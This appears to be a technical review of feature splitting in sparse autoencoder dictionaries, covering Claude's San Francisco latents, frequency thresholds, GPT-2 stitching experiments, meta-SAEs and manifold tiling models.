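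Templeton and colleagues ran a causal test on other place latents. They gave Claude an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off each active latent in turn and measured how much the score for "Sacramento" fell relative to "Albany". Latents for California and Los Angeles were among the five with the largest effects. When the sentence was about his team's biggest rival instead, these two had little effect. The researchers call this a somewhat cherry-picked example, but the method would also work for San Francisco. One could find sentences where the 1M latent matters and switch off the eleven 34M latents together on the same sentences.

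### Dead latents and the real ratio of sizes

Going from one latent to eleven looks like modest growth for a dictionary that became 32 times as large. But many latents in the larger dictionaries are dead, meaning that they never fired on a test sample of 10 million tokens. Multiplying the dictionary sizes by the reported shares gives the approximate number of live latents:

| Dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents | Size relative to 1M | Live latents relative to 1M | San Francisco latents |
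|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4M | 35% | 2.7 million | 4 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 34M | 65% | 11.7 million | 32 | 11.4 | 11 |

The San Francisco family grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of live latents, making up roughly one in a million of them in each dictionary. If larger dictionaries used most of their extra capacity to divide subjects that smaller ones already covered, the family's share should have risen. With only one family and such small counts, the steady share could easily be a coincidence, but the same calculation for a few hundred subjects would be informative.

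### Earthquake latents without a parent

Some latents in the larger dictionaries seem to cover subjects that the smallest one lacked. In the same neighbourhood, Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents from the 4M and 34M dictionaries. The 1M dictionary has no counterpart there, and even the nearest 1M latents seem unrelated. The San Francisco latents divide a subject that already had a latent, whereas the earthquake latents appear to be new. (Later researchers tried to count how many latents are of each kind.)

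The comparison covers only one neighbourhood, so the 1M dictionary could still have an earthquake latent elsewhere, perhaps near other natural disasters. That seems likely if "earthquake" occurs more than about once in a million tokens, given the relation between frequency and dictionary size described below. In that case, the new latents might be about earthquakes in and around San Francisco, and their parent might be outside the neighbourhood.

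A dictionary can also reconstruct a subject that has no latent of its own. One of the passages that most strongly activates the 1M California latent lists the state's hazards, starting with earthquakes. Scaling Monosemanticity makes a similar point about New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining a latent for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York state.

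### How common a concept must be

To find out which concepts have latents, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent from the text on which it fires. A person then judged whether any explanation identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation like "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" didn't count, but replacing "such as" with "especially" was just enough to make it count.

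*Scaling Monosemanticity* found latents in the 34M dictionary for only about 60% of London's boroughs. Claude could list every borough when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them, so the missing latents don't reflect missing knowledge. The paper concludes that the model probably contains many more features than those found.

The 60% figure could be too low because the search included only the five strongest latents. In the Kobe Bryant experiment, the Lakers and California latents had some of the largest effects on the answer but ranked only 70th and 97th by activation across the sentence. But a latent for only part of a concept passes the test, so any of the eleven San Francisco latents could count as covering San Francisco, even if no latent for the whole city remained. The coverage figures therefore can't show whether a general latent survived a split.

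The authors then compared coverage with frequency for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, using 100 to 200 concepts in each group. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and counted how often that word appeared, with a space on either side, in data similar to the autoencoders' training set. (Some ambiguity remained. The count for the element lead includes the verb.) Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have one was similar in all four groups, and in each dictionary it was slightly below

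$$f_{50\%} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

where $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live latents. When the authors multiplied each frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

For the 34M dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, the rule gives 1/12,000,000, or about 83 mentions per billion tokens. It gives about 970 for the 1M dictionary and 370 for the 4M dictionary. At these frequencies, a concept has an even chance of having a latent, so some rarer concepts have latents and some more common ones don't.

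*Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests a possible link to Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item is roughly $1/n$ as common as the first. If a dictionary covers the most common concepts first, ten times as many live latents would reach concepts ten times as rare. This would explain why the threshold falls in proportion to the number of live latents, but it assumes that each concept has one latent, and San Francisco has more than one.

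The rule can accommodate splitting if it also applies to parts of a subject. Suppose the following frequencies, which are invented:

| Subject | Mentions per billion tokens | Smallest dictionary likely to have a latent |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 20,000 | 1M |
| One of its neighbourhoods | 600 | 4M |
| One of its museums | 150 | 34M |
| One of its side streets | 20 | none of the three |

On this account, the 34M dictionary can have eleven latents for San Francisco and none for some London boroughs because parts of San Francisco come up more often in the training text than those boroughs. The account also makes the difference between a split and a new concept less clear. A latent for the borough of Camden covers a new concept, but it would also be a child of any London latent that used to fire on text about Camden.

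Frequency may not be the whole explanation. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers a feature that varies continuously, represented by points on a circle. Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents divide the circle into smaller and smaller arcs, and each division lowers the loss slightly. If real features behave this way, a dictionary might keep dividing a common feature instead of learning a rarer one. This could also explain why San Francisco gains latents while some boroughs still have none, though nobody has shown that it does.

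Finding the rarer concepts with a bigger dictionary would take a lot of compute. By the rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an autoencoder needs a fixed number of training examples of each concept, its training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data, so 83 times as many live latents would take nearly 7,000 times as much compute if the share of dead latents stayed the same.

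The definition of a dead latent is also unreliable for rare concepts. A latent that fires at random, on average once in 12 million tokens, has about a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million. Some "dead" latents may therefore respond to rare subjects, in which case the dictionary has more than 12 million live latents. But latents often fire weakly on text outside their main subject, which makes such mistakes less common.

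### Naming latents after their strongest examples

All of these results depend on the names given to latents, which are based largely on the text where each latent fires most strongly. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, AIZI (2024) objects that such names give a false sense of security, citing data from the Claude study itself. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of the bridge latent from 0 (text irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (text that fits the description cleanly). Strong activations fitted the description well, but weak ones fitted it much less well. From the published plot, AIZI judges that the typical activation is irrelevant to the bridge and that the name fits fewer than 10% of activations.

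Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the latent also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. They suggest that activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is relevant, or how central an example is. The autoencoder might also separate features imperfectly, other features might interfere, or their description of the latent might be slightly wrong. They worry less about weak activations because strong ones have the most influence on the model. They also report that setting the weakest activations to zero can make latents more specific without much loss in reconstruction.

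A reply to AIZI's post proposes weighting each activation by its strength. Suppose a latent fires at a strength of 20 on 10 tokens about the bridge and at a strength of 1 on 90 tokens about something else. The name "Golden Gate Bridge" then fits 10% of the tokens but 69% of the total activation. Both sides can therefore be right, because the name describes most of what the latent adds to the reconstruction but is a poor guide to when it fires. This matters when a latent is used as an alarm. AIZI points out that, for a latent that responds to errors in code, a low threshold would cause many false alarms and a high one would miss real errors.

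The objection implies that the eleven latents in the San Francisco family may overlap more than their names suggest. For instance, the bridge latent responds weakly to other landmarks, so it could fire alongside a latent for Alcatraz. The 1M parent may also respond weakly to places outside the city. "Fine-grained" therefore describes the later latents' strongest examples, and the latents may or may not divide the text about San Francisco cleanly.

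Some of the latents may share a description. When Templeton and colleagues showed Claude a picture of the bridge, the latents that responded most strongly included 34M/25347244 and 34M/23363748. They describe both as firing on places and things in San Francisco and on the city's phone numbers. They don't say whether these two are among the eleven. If they are, the eleven latents have fewer than eleven distinct descriptions.

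General latents can also remain active alongside specific ones. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires most strongly, but the next four include one for the word "bridge" in several languages and another for landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. In the idealised split, specific latents would have replaced these general ones.

Automatic labels add another source of error. Neuronpedia lists three machine-written explanations for latent 1668 in one GPT-2 small dictionary: the "E" at the start of "Eiffel", mentions of the letter E, and references to the Eiffel Tower. For latent 11651 in the same dictionary, it lists "mentions of the Eiffel Tower" and a broader label about famous landmarks. The same model wrote "references to the Eiffel Tower" for the first latent and "mentions of the Eiffel Tower" for the second. Someone who saw only those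 two labels could easily mistake a spelling latent for half of a split Eiffel Tower latent.

### Later checks

No published study appears to have tracked a city's latents across open dictionaries of increasing size. AIZI made the nearest thing to a wider count in Claude, taking the 22 latents from the 1M dictionary in Anthropic's appendix of safety-related examples and looking for related latents from the 34M dictionary in the same appendix. Only 7 of the 22 had a related latent. As a reply pointed out, the appendix is a selection from millions of latents, so the count is weak evidence that the other 15 disappeared.

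The appendix may contain another family. It lists one 1M latent for discussion of biological weapons and warfare, and at least four 34M latents with labels mainly about biological weapons. One of these labels mentions terrorist groups, but the other three are hard to tell apart. Without data on when each latent fires, we can't tell whether the latents divide the subject or overlap.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found the same difficulty when they tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with open dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. They extracted latents and used them to change the model's output, but had trouble distinguishing latents with similar themes. They point out that training fixes the number of latents without limiting how similar they can be, so two latents can each make sense on their own but have no clear boundary between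 them.

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration in which Anthropic made Claude keep referring to the Golden Gate Bridge. Adjusting several Eiffel Tower latents in Llama 3.1 8B at once worked only marginally better than adjusting a single well-chosen one. This suggests that latents with the same name don't necessarily each contribute something separate, but it doesn't test splitting, because the experiment didn't compare dictionary sizes.

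The most relevant measurement is sensitivity, or how reliably a latent fires on text that resembles its known examples. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to measure, partly because they had difficulty generating suitable text without bias. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation in each language.

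Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) automated such a test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 excerpts that activate a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured sensitivity as the fraction of the new texts that activated the latent. For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of about a million. Human judges rated the new text indistinguishable from the real examples 79% of the time when it failed to activate the latent and 83% of the time when it did.

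Narrower latents don't automatically score lower on this test, because the new text imitates the narrow examples they fire on. A latent for Alcatraz only has to fire on text about Alcatraz. But scores would fall if a parent latent split into latents that a reader can't tell apart. For example, if two latents with the same description each fired on a random half of the text about San Francisco, each would have a sensitivity of about 0.5. Tian and colleagues don't test whether such pairs explain the decline. Their method also excludes latents that fire fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens. That minimum is about 90 times the frequency at which a concept has a 50% chance of having a latent in Claude's 34M dictionary, so the rarest members of a family like San Francisco's would probably not qualify.

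## Tests on GPT-2 and other open models

In July 2024, Bussmann and Leask tried to count how many latents in a larger dictionary are new, like Claude's earthquake latents, and how many repeat what a smaller dictionary already covered, like the San Francisco family. They used dictionaries for GPT-2 small, an open language model from OpenAI. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues extended the work in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

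They trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 8, doubling the size from 768 latents up to 98,304. All eight used the same sparsity penalty and amount of training text, so the series isolates the effect of size better than the Claude dictionaries do. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active latents per token rose only from 35 to 44.

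### Inserting latents into a smaller dictionary

The method, which they call stitching, takes a latent $j$ from a larger dictionary and adds its output to the smaller dictionary's reconstruction:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{new}} = \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{small}} + f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

The error should fall if the latent represents something the smaller dictionary misses, and rise if the smaller dictionary already represents it, because the new reconstruction then includes it twice.

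For example, latent 1290 in the 1,536-latent dictionary fires on "with", as does a latent in the 768-latent dictionary, and their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Latent 903 in the larger dictionary fires on "make sure" and has no such counterpart. Its closest match in the smaller dictionary, with a similarity of 0.35, fires on words like "suggest" and "note". The smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher when latent 903 is active than when it is inactive, compared with a difference of 0.29 for the larger dictionary.

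Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers sorted them using a similarity threshold of 0.7. Latents with no match above 0.7 in the smaller dictionary count as new, and the rest count as restating latents it already has. The researchers chose 0.7 somewhat arbitrarily, near the point above which most insertions raise the error rather than lower it.

A simplified case shows why the change might come there. Suppose an activation vector has length 1, the larger dictionary's latent reconstructs it exactly, and the only relevant latent in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of $c$ with it. The smaller dictionary's best reconstruction leaves a squared error of $1 - c^2$. After the insertion, the new latent supplies the whole vector, and the old latent's contribution, of length $c$, becomes the error. Insertion therefore helps only if

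$$c^2 < 1 - c^2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad c < \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

The threshold can fail when several latents in the smaller dictionary are relevant. A composite of three equally strong features at right angles has a similarity of only 0.58 with each feature, so it would count as new even if the smaller dictionary already had a latent for each of them. Inserting the composite would raise the error, which would reveal the problem.

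Bussmann and Leask inserted each of the 1,536 latents into the 768-latent dictionary, one at a time:

| Latents in the larger dictionary | Lower the error | Raise the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New (similarity at most 0.7) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Restating (similarity above 0.7) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

Only 29 of the new latents raised the error, so hidden composites don't seem to be a large problem for this pair. The restating group is less uniform, since almost a third of its latents lowered the error.

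Adding all 657 new latents together reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. The 1,536-latent dictionary's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the new latents account for roughly half of the improvement. To add the remaining latents, the researchers linked latents with a similarity above 0.7 and swapped each linked group from one dictionary to the other. Most swaps raised the error when made alone, but almost all reduced the number of active latents. This fits the idea that restating latents mainly make the code sparser.

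Some groups contain one parent and two children, as in the early examples. In others, one latent in the larger dictionary is close to several in the smaller one, as we'd expect of a composite.

An earlier objection was that similar decoder vectors don't guarantee similar activations. In GPT-2, decoder similarity and activation similarity agree well for close matches. Among pairs with a similarity above 0.5, one measure explains 87% of the variance in the other. This supports using decoder vectors to find near-copies, but it is little evidence about weaker matches, such as the nearest neighbours of the "make sure" latent.

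Bussmann and Leask also built combined dictionaries by collecting the new latents from each size and retraining the decoder. One with about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. However, the combined dictionaries use many more latents per token, so the lower error isn't a clear improvement. One with 10,485 latents had about 110 active per token, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288.

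### How many latents are new

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report that only a third of the latents are new when a dictionary doubles in size. They credit this to Leask and colleagues, who plot the share of new latents for each pair of sizes but don't state an overall figure. The number probably comes from the 2024 post, which gives about 35% of latents as new and 65% as restatements but doesn't specify which pairs of sizes this covers. In the one doubling with published counts, from 768 to 1,536, 657 of the 1,536 latents are new, or 43%.

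The share of new latents also depends on the definition. If a latent counts as new whenever inserting it lowers the error, 909 of the 1,536 (59%) are new. As a control, Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. About 6% would therefore look new even without an increase in size, far below 43%.

A latent can be new by this measure even if the smaller dictionary had a latent for its subject. Suppose a parent points along the average of $k$ equally common children, and each pair of children has a similarity of $\rho$. The parent's similarity to each child is then

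$$c = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.45, this value is 0.85 for two children, 0.73 for seven and 0.68 for thirty. All thirty children would count as new, even though they are as closely related to one another as the two children are. The published shares therefore measure how many directions are new, and some of those directions may be finer divisions of an old subject.

Despite this uncertainty, the results qualify the early account of splitting. Much of what a larger dictionary adds repeats what a smaller one already represents, but a substantial part is information the smaller one lacked. The presence of new information supports Templeton and colleagues' view that larger dictionaries also cover new concepts.

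Leask and colleagues repeated the test on two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Both kinds of latent appeared again, but insertions changed from helpful to harmful at a similarity of about 0.4, so a share calculated with the GPT-2 threshold would not mean the same thing in Gemma. The threshold may differ because several latents in the smaller dictionary often represent parts of the same thing, as in the composite example. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, a workshop version of the work, also describes both kinds in Pythia-410M.

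Sparsity may also affect the shares. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tests this on networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on small logic problems that limit how many meaningful features can exist. When the L1 coefficient was at least 0.1, the number of features found levelled off as dictionaries grew from 32 to 1,024 latents. At 0.01, it kept rising, which the paper attributes to splitting. The GPT-2 series used only one sparsity penalty, so it can't show how much its shares would change with another.

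### The weekday latent

The days of the week make a good test of splitting because it is clear which seven latents a general weekday latent should split into. In reply to a comment on their post, Bussmann and Leask reported that the 768-latent dictionary has a single weekday latent, while the 49,152-latent dictionary has separate latents for individual days and some that fire on several days.

*Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, a follow-up post, examines the family across all eight dictionaries. The researchers gave GPT-2 the names of the days of the week and collected the latents that fired strongly. They counted a latent as specific to one day if that day was the strongest token in each of its top 20 examples. In the largest dictionary, with 98,304 latents, they found ten weekday latents, of which seven are each specific to a different day and three fire on all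 seven days.

The days of the week are a clearer case than San Francisco, because they are a known set and each day has its own latent. But three latents still cover all seven days, so the narrow latents have not entirely replaced the general one. The top 20 examples can't show whether those three latents still fire fully on every day or have gaps like those in the first-letter latents.

When the researchers plotted the decoder vectors, the original weekday latent lay near the mean of the weekday latents from all the dictionaries. This makes sense if each day's vector combines a shared weekday part with a part of its own. Averaging over the days mostly cancels the individual parts, so the average is a good choice for a dictionary with only one weekday latent. But the plot shows only the two directions in which the weekday latents differ most, so the vectors could be further apart in other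 dimensions.

The commenter asked whether the children of a split latent are alternatives, like separate days, or directions that combine, like red, green and blue. The commenter expected that if the days lay in a plane, one latent would split first into three, enough to span the plane, and then into seven. The researchers' early plot showed three points between the parent and the individual days, but these were the multi-day latents from the 49,152-latent dictionary, not a separate stage of splitting.

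Months split the same way as days, with one latent in the smallest dictionary and many specific ones in larger ones. Years split less neatly. Only the largest dictionaries had more than a few latents for single years, and most year latents fired on a range of years or on a pattern such as the start and end of each decade.

### Decomposing latents with a second autoencoder

If the narrow latents in a large dictionary are composites, it should be possible to break them into parts. Leask and colleagues tried this by training a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. Each vector in the 49,152-latent dictionary became one training example. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents of its own, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to approximate each vector:

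$$\mathbf{d}_i \approx \sum_k a_{ik}\,\mathbf{m}_k$$

Here $\mathbf{m}_k$ is the decoder vector of meta-latent $k$, and $a_{ik}$ is how strongly it fires on latent $i$.

In the best-known example, a latent for Albert Einstein decomposes into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposes into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

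To check whether such descriptions are informative, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the original latent's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance.

The meta-latents explain 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. For comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space. A trained autoencoder would do somewhat better on random vectors, but 55% is high enough to suggest that the latents share parts. The other 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

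The meta-latents also resemble latents in ordinary dictionaries of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's decoder vector with its closest match from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the approximation of the large dictionary's latents became only slightly worse. Many latents in the large dictionary can therefore be approximated by combining a few latents from a small one, whereas in the simple picture of splitting each child would refine a single parent.

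I don't think this establishes that GPT-2 lacks a feature for Einstein. GPT-2 might represent Einstein separately and activate its features for Germany and science alongside. Since Einstein was always a German-born scientist, the sparsity penalty would favour combining these into one latent, much as "starts with S" was combined into the latent for "short". Alternatively, GPT-2's Einstein feature might itself point partly towards Germany and science. The decoder vector could look the same in both cases. Shi and colleagues argue more generally that telling such cases apart requires evidence about the model's representation as well as the dictionary's reconstruction.

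### The case against a canonical dictionary

Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that large enough dictionaries would approach a set of true features. Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be divided further). They argue that small dictionaries are incomplete, because inserting new latents improves them, while large ones contain latents that break down into parts and so aren't atomic. They conclude that no single size yields a canonical set, and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

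They didn't find a best dictionary size in their benchmarks either. When they used single latents to predict labelled properties, such as the sentiment of a review, the effect of size varied across the eight datasets. A second test measured how well researchers could remove one concept without affecting others. Results generally worsened as dictionaries grew, but not steadily.

Leask and colleagues' evidence is stronger against the claim that their dictionaries found canonical units than against the claim that such units exist. Training might favour composites at every size even if the model has a definite set of features. Dorrell makes a related argument that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting" hierarchies, so splitting is not evidence that the network doesn't encode them. Leask and colleagues remain uncertain whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models,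 and none of their dictionaries was as large as those for Claude.

### Families in other open models

Families of related latents also appear in other models, which supports the early claim that they are common. But the studies vary in how well they test whether a particular latent splits.

The most direct attempt to cause a split is *Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting*, an undated blog post about a one-layer model with GELU activations. Its author started with a 512-latent dictionary in which latent 240 fires on hyphens in phrases such as "long-standing", "8-speed" and "multi-channel", and tried to get narrower hyphen latents in a 4,096-latent dictionary. Several dictionaries trained in the usual way failed to split the latent as intended.

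The author then trained only on data selected for activating latent 240 above 2. Of eight runs with 4,096 latents on this data, six succeeded, one found two of the three intended latents, and one failed. A dictionary with only 512 latents also failed on this data, so the method seems to need both extra latents and suitable training data. The selection still kept about 72% of the dataset, far more than hyphens alone would account for, so it is hard to know exactly what changed.

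Some of these runs began with the weights of the smaller dictionary instead of random ones. In runs where the author also removed latent 240's contribution from the loss, it was still the strongest latent on hyphens at first, but other latents became stronger after a few batches. These runs come closer to showing a latent as it splits than a comparison of two finished dictionaries does, although removing the latent's contribution meant that training favored latents that could replace it. The experiment covers only one latent, and the author judged success from that latent's examples.

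Bussmann and colleagues traced another family in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, using dictionaries of 30 to 10,000 latents. In the 300-latent dictionary, one latent fires on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily" and "Sue". In the 1,000-latent dictionary, its counterpart no longer fires on "Lily", which has its own latent. This combines splitting with absorption, because the general latent remains but now has an exception.

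He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, compared dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents for Llama 3.1 8B. They chose one latent for historical events that harmed humanity, then collected its six closest neighbours from each of two smaller dictionaries and its 24 closest from a larger one. All 36 concern wars, pandemics, disasters or similar events. The least similar pair has a cosine similarity of 0.28, compared with a maximum of about 0.1 among random vectors.

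The larger dictionary has a latent that fires only on Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller dictionaries is a general latent for historical movements. He and colleagues cite this as evidence that wider dictionaries learn new features rather than just common combinations of old ones. The Brexit latent is a plausible example of a new feature, but they didn't insert it into a smaller dictionary or check whether several latents there already represented Brexit together. They also selected the neighbourhood by hand, so the example can't show how often new latents appear.

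*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* extends the comparison to embeddings of scientific abstracts. Its three main dictionaries have 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, with 16, 32 and 64 active at a time. An astronomy latent for periodicity appears at every size, and the largest dictionary adds narrower ones, including one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars (a kind of active galaxy). A latent for O-type stars also appears at all three sizes but does not split.

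The number of active latents rises with dictionary size in these examples, so they don't isolate the effect of size. When the researchers kept the number active at 16, more than 1,100 latents, over a third of the smallest dictionary, recurred at all three sizes with similarities above 0.95. Far fewer recurred when more latents could be active, so the number that recur depends on sparsity.

Nearest-neighbour matching also produced a false family. The latent for luminous blue variables, a type of star, was the closest match for two latents in the largest dictionary, one about Lyman break galaxies and the other about the Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi cosmological model. They were probably matched because their abbreviations, LBV, LBG and LTB, look alike.

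The paper's consistency check suggests that other families are unreliable too. If latents split cleanly, matching the largest dictionary directly to the smallest should give the same families as matching through the middle-sized one. Apart from some small families that matched perfectly, the families produced by the two methods usually shared no more than 60% of their members.

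## Splitting as a matter of resolution

The idea of "true features", which Leask and colleagues questioned, comes from Bricken and colleagues' general explanation of the families they found. They conjectured that dictionary learning with an unlimited number of latents would return an idealised set of features, many of them in groups of similar features that the model packs very close together. A dictionary with too few latents to represent each feature separately would instead return less specific latents that cover roughly the same features. On this account, A/0's single base64 latent represents several base64 features at low resolution, and A/1's three latents represent the same features at a higher resolution.

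The conjecture also explains why similar features lie close together. Features that make similar next tokens likely need similar activity in the MLP's neurons. For example, the token after almost any full stop is likely to begin with a space and a capital letter, so features for full stops in different contexts should have similar directions. In Anthropic's earlier toy models, by contrast, features repel one another and spread out evenly.

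If the conjecture is right, researchers don't need to know the exact number of features before choosing a dictionary size. A small dictionary would summarize a large model, and they could use a larger one to study the subjects that interest them, as the team did with base64. The conjecture would also explain the " P" and base64 latents that at first looked like bugs.

According to the same paper, if a model has a definite number of features, a dictionary of the wrong size should "fail gracefully" by showing them more coarsely or finely. The paper cautions, however, that features may not all be single directions. A feature that varies continuously in two or more dimensions, called a feature manifold, may have no unique description as a finite list of directions. The question of the "correct number of features" would then be ill-posed, and the team suggests this might be why splitting continued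 as their dictionaries grew.

The resolution reading therefore contains two claims. The first is that small and large dictionaries represent the same content at different levels of detail. The second is that there is a finest level of detail, which could be false even if the first claim is true.

### What the 2024 report kept

Templeton and colleagues kept the description of the features a parent splits into as close to the parent, related to it and more specific, but they don't say that splitting has an end point. They think Claude 3 Sonnet probably has orders of magnitude more features than their dictionaries contain. They have no estimate of the total, and they question whether it makes sense to think in terms of one.

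They also warn that "messy feature splitting" could mislead people who use latents to study safety. Fine-grained concepts about AI or dishonesty might be grouped into latents in different ways, and some results might depend on the grouping. They say they had seen no evidence of this.

Suppose a model distinguishes lies in conversation, financial fraud, bluffing in novels and secrets about surprise parties. One dictionary has a latent for lies and fraud and another for bluffs and surprises. A second dictionary, trained the same way, groups lies with bluffs and fraud with surprises. Someone who uses the second dictionary's "lying" latent as an alarm will get false alarms from novels and miss fraud. If splitting is a matter of resolution, a dictionary large enough to separate all four would solve the problem. The first-letter latents are less encouraging, because they had more irregular gaps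 in larger dictionaries.

### Three predictions

Suppose each latent in a small dictionary represents a group of true features, and a larger dictionary divides these groups further. Three predictions follow:

- The children together fire wherever the parent fired.
- Each child has only one parent, so families nest inside one another.
- Once every feature has its own latent, extra latents have nothing left to represent, and the number of distinct live latents levels off.

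The first prediction holds fairly well. The three base64 latents seem to cover the original latent's tokens, and latents for all seven days replaced the weekday latent. But in cases of absorption, such as "short", the tokens a general latent misses can be covered by a latent that nobody would identify as its child. The information is still in the dictionary, but the recognizable children don't cover all of the parent's tokens.

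The observations support nesting less well. In the technical-writing family, latents merge as well as split, and in the dictionaries for scientific abstracts, different ways of matching usually gave different families. This is weaker evidence against the resolution reading than it seems, because two good summaries of the same features don't have to nest. Suppose six features lie at equal distances along a line, and each latent covers a group of neighbours. With two latents, the groupings with the least squared error are features 1–3 and 4–6. With three, they are 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. The middle latent has two parents, although both dictionaries describe the same six features. Families should nest reliably only if the features form well-separated clusters.

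None of the language-model families described so far clearly levels off. A/4 has over a hundred latents for "the", and the San Francisco family grew in step with the number of live latents. The 34M dictionary still lacked latents for about 40% of London's boroughs, so the fact that 65% of its latents were dead doesn't clearly show that it had run out of features to represent. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce the number of dead latents. Peng and colleagues found that most latents in a dictionary of about 4,000 recur at every larger size, which suggests that many latents become stable even though the total can keep growing.

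### Latents as tiles on a continuous feature

The main rival explanation is that latents divide up feature manifolds. If a model represents temperature as a curve through activation space, for example, each latent might cover a stretch of the curve, and the latents in a larger dictionary would cover shorter stretches. The child latents would be close to their parent and have related but more specific meanings, as the early reports describe, but there would be no finest set of latents.

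A circle shows why training might favour this. Place $n$ decoder vectors of length 1 evenly around a circle of radius 1, and reconstruct each point exactly from the two nearest vectors. The average total activation, which determines the L1 penalty, is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

This is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. Each additional latent brings it slightly closer to its lower bound of 1. This agrees with the circle experiment in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, by Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath, where the gains continued for dozens of latents.

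The days of the week can't show which explanation is right. GPT-2 represents them roughly in a circle, but text contains only seven days, so both explanations predict that splitting should stop at seven. Temperatures or colours would be a better test, because there is no natural limit to how finely they can be divided.

### How tiling could crowd out rare features

Latents that tile a common feature compete with latents for rare features. Suppose a continuous feature occurs on 1% of tokens, and one more tile would lower the loss on those tokens by 0.001. A rare feature occurs on one token in a million, and its first latent would lower the loss there by 0.9. The tile lowers the average loss per token by 0.00001, about eleven times as much as the rare feature's latent, so training should produce the tile instead.

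Michaud and colleagues turn this competition into a scaling model. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ of the dictionary's $N$ latents, training minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it is present. This assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that features occupy spaces at right angles. The authors acknowledge that absorption violates these assumptions.

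If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent is enough for each, and a dictionary of $N$ latents finds the $N$ most common features. This fits the finding that Claude's dictionaries cover concepts roughly in order of frequency. For continuous features, the model assumes two power laws:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

A large $\alpha$ means features quickly become rarer down the list. A small $\beta$ means the loss on each feature keeps falling slowly as the feature gains latents, which encourages tiling. The best allocation gives feature $i$ a number of latents proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$.

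When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, the exponent is 0.7. A dictionary a thousand times as large would represent only about 126 times as many features, and the share of latents that represent new features would keep falling as the dictionary grew.

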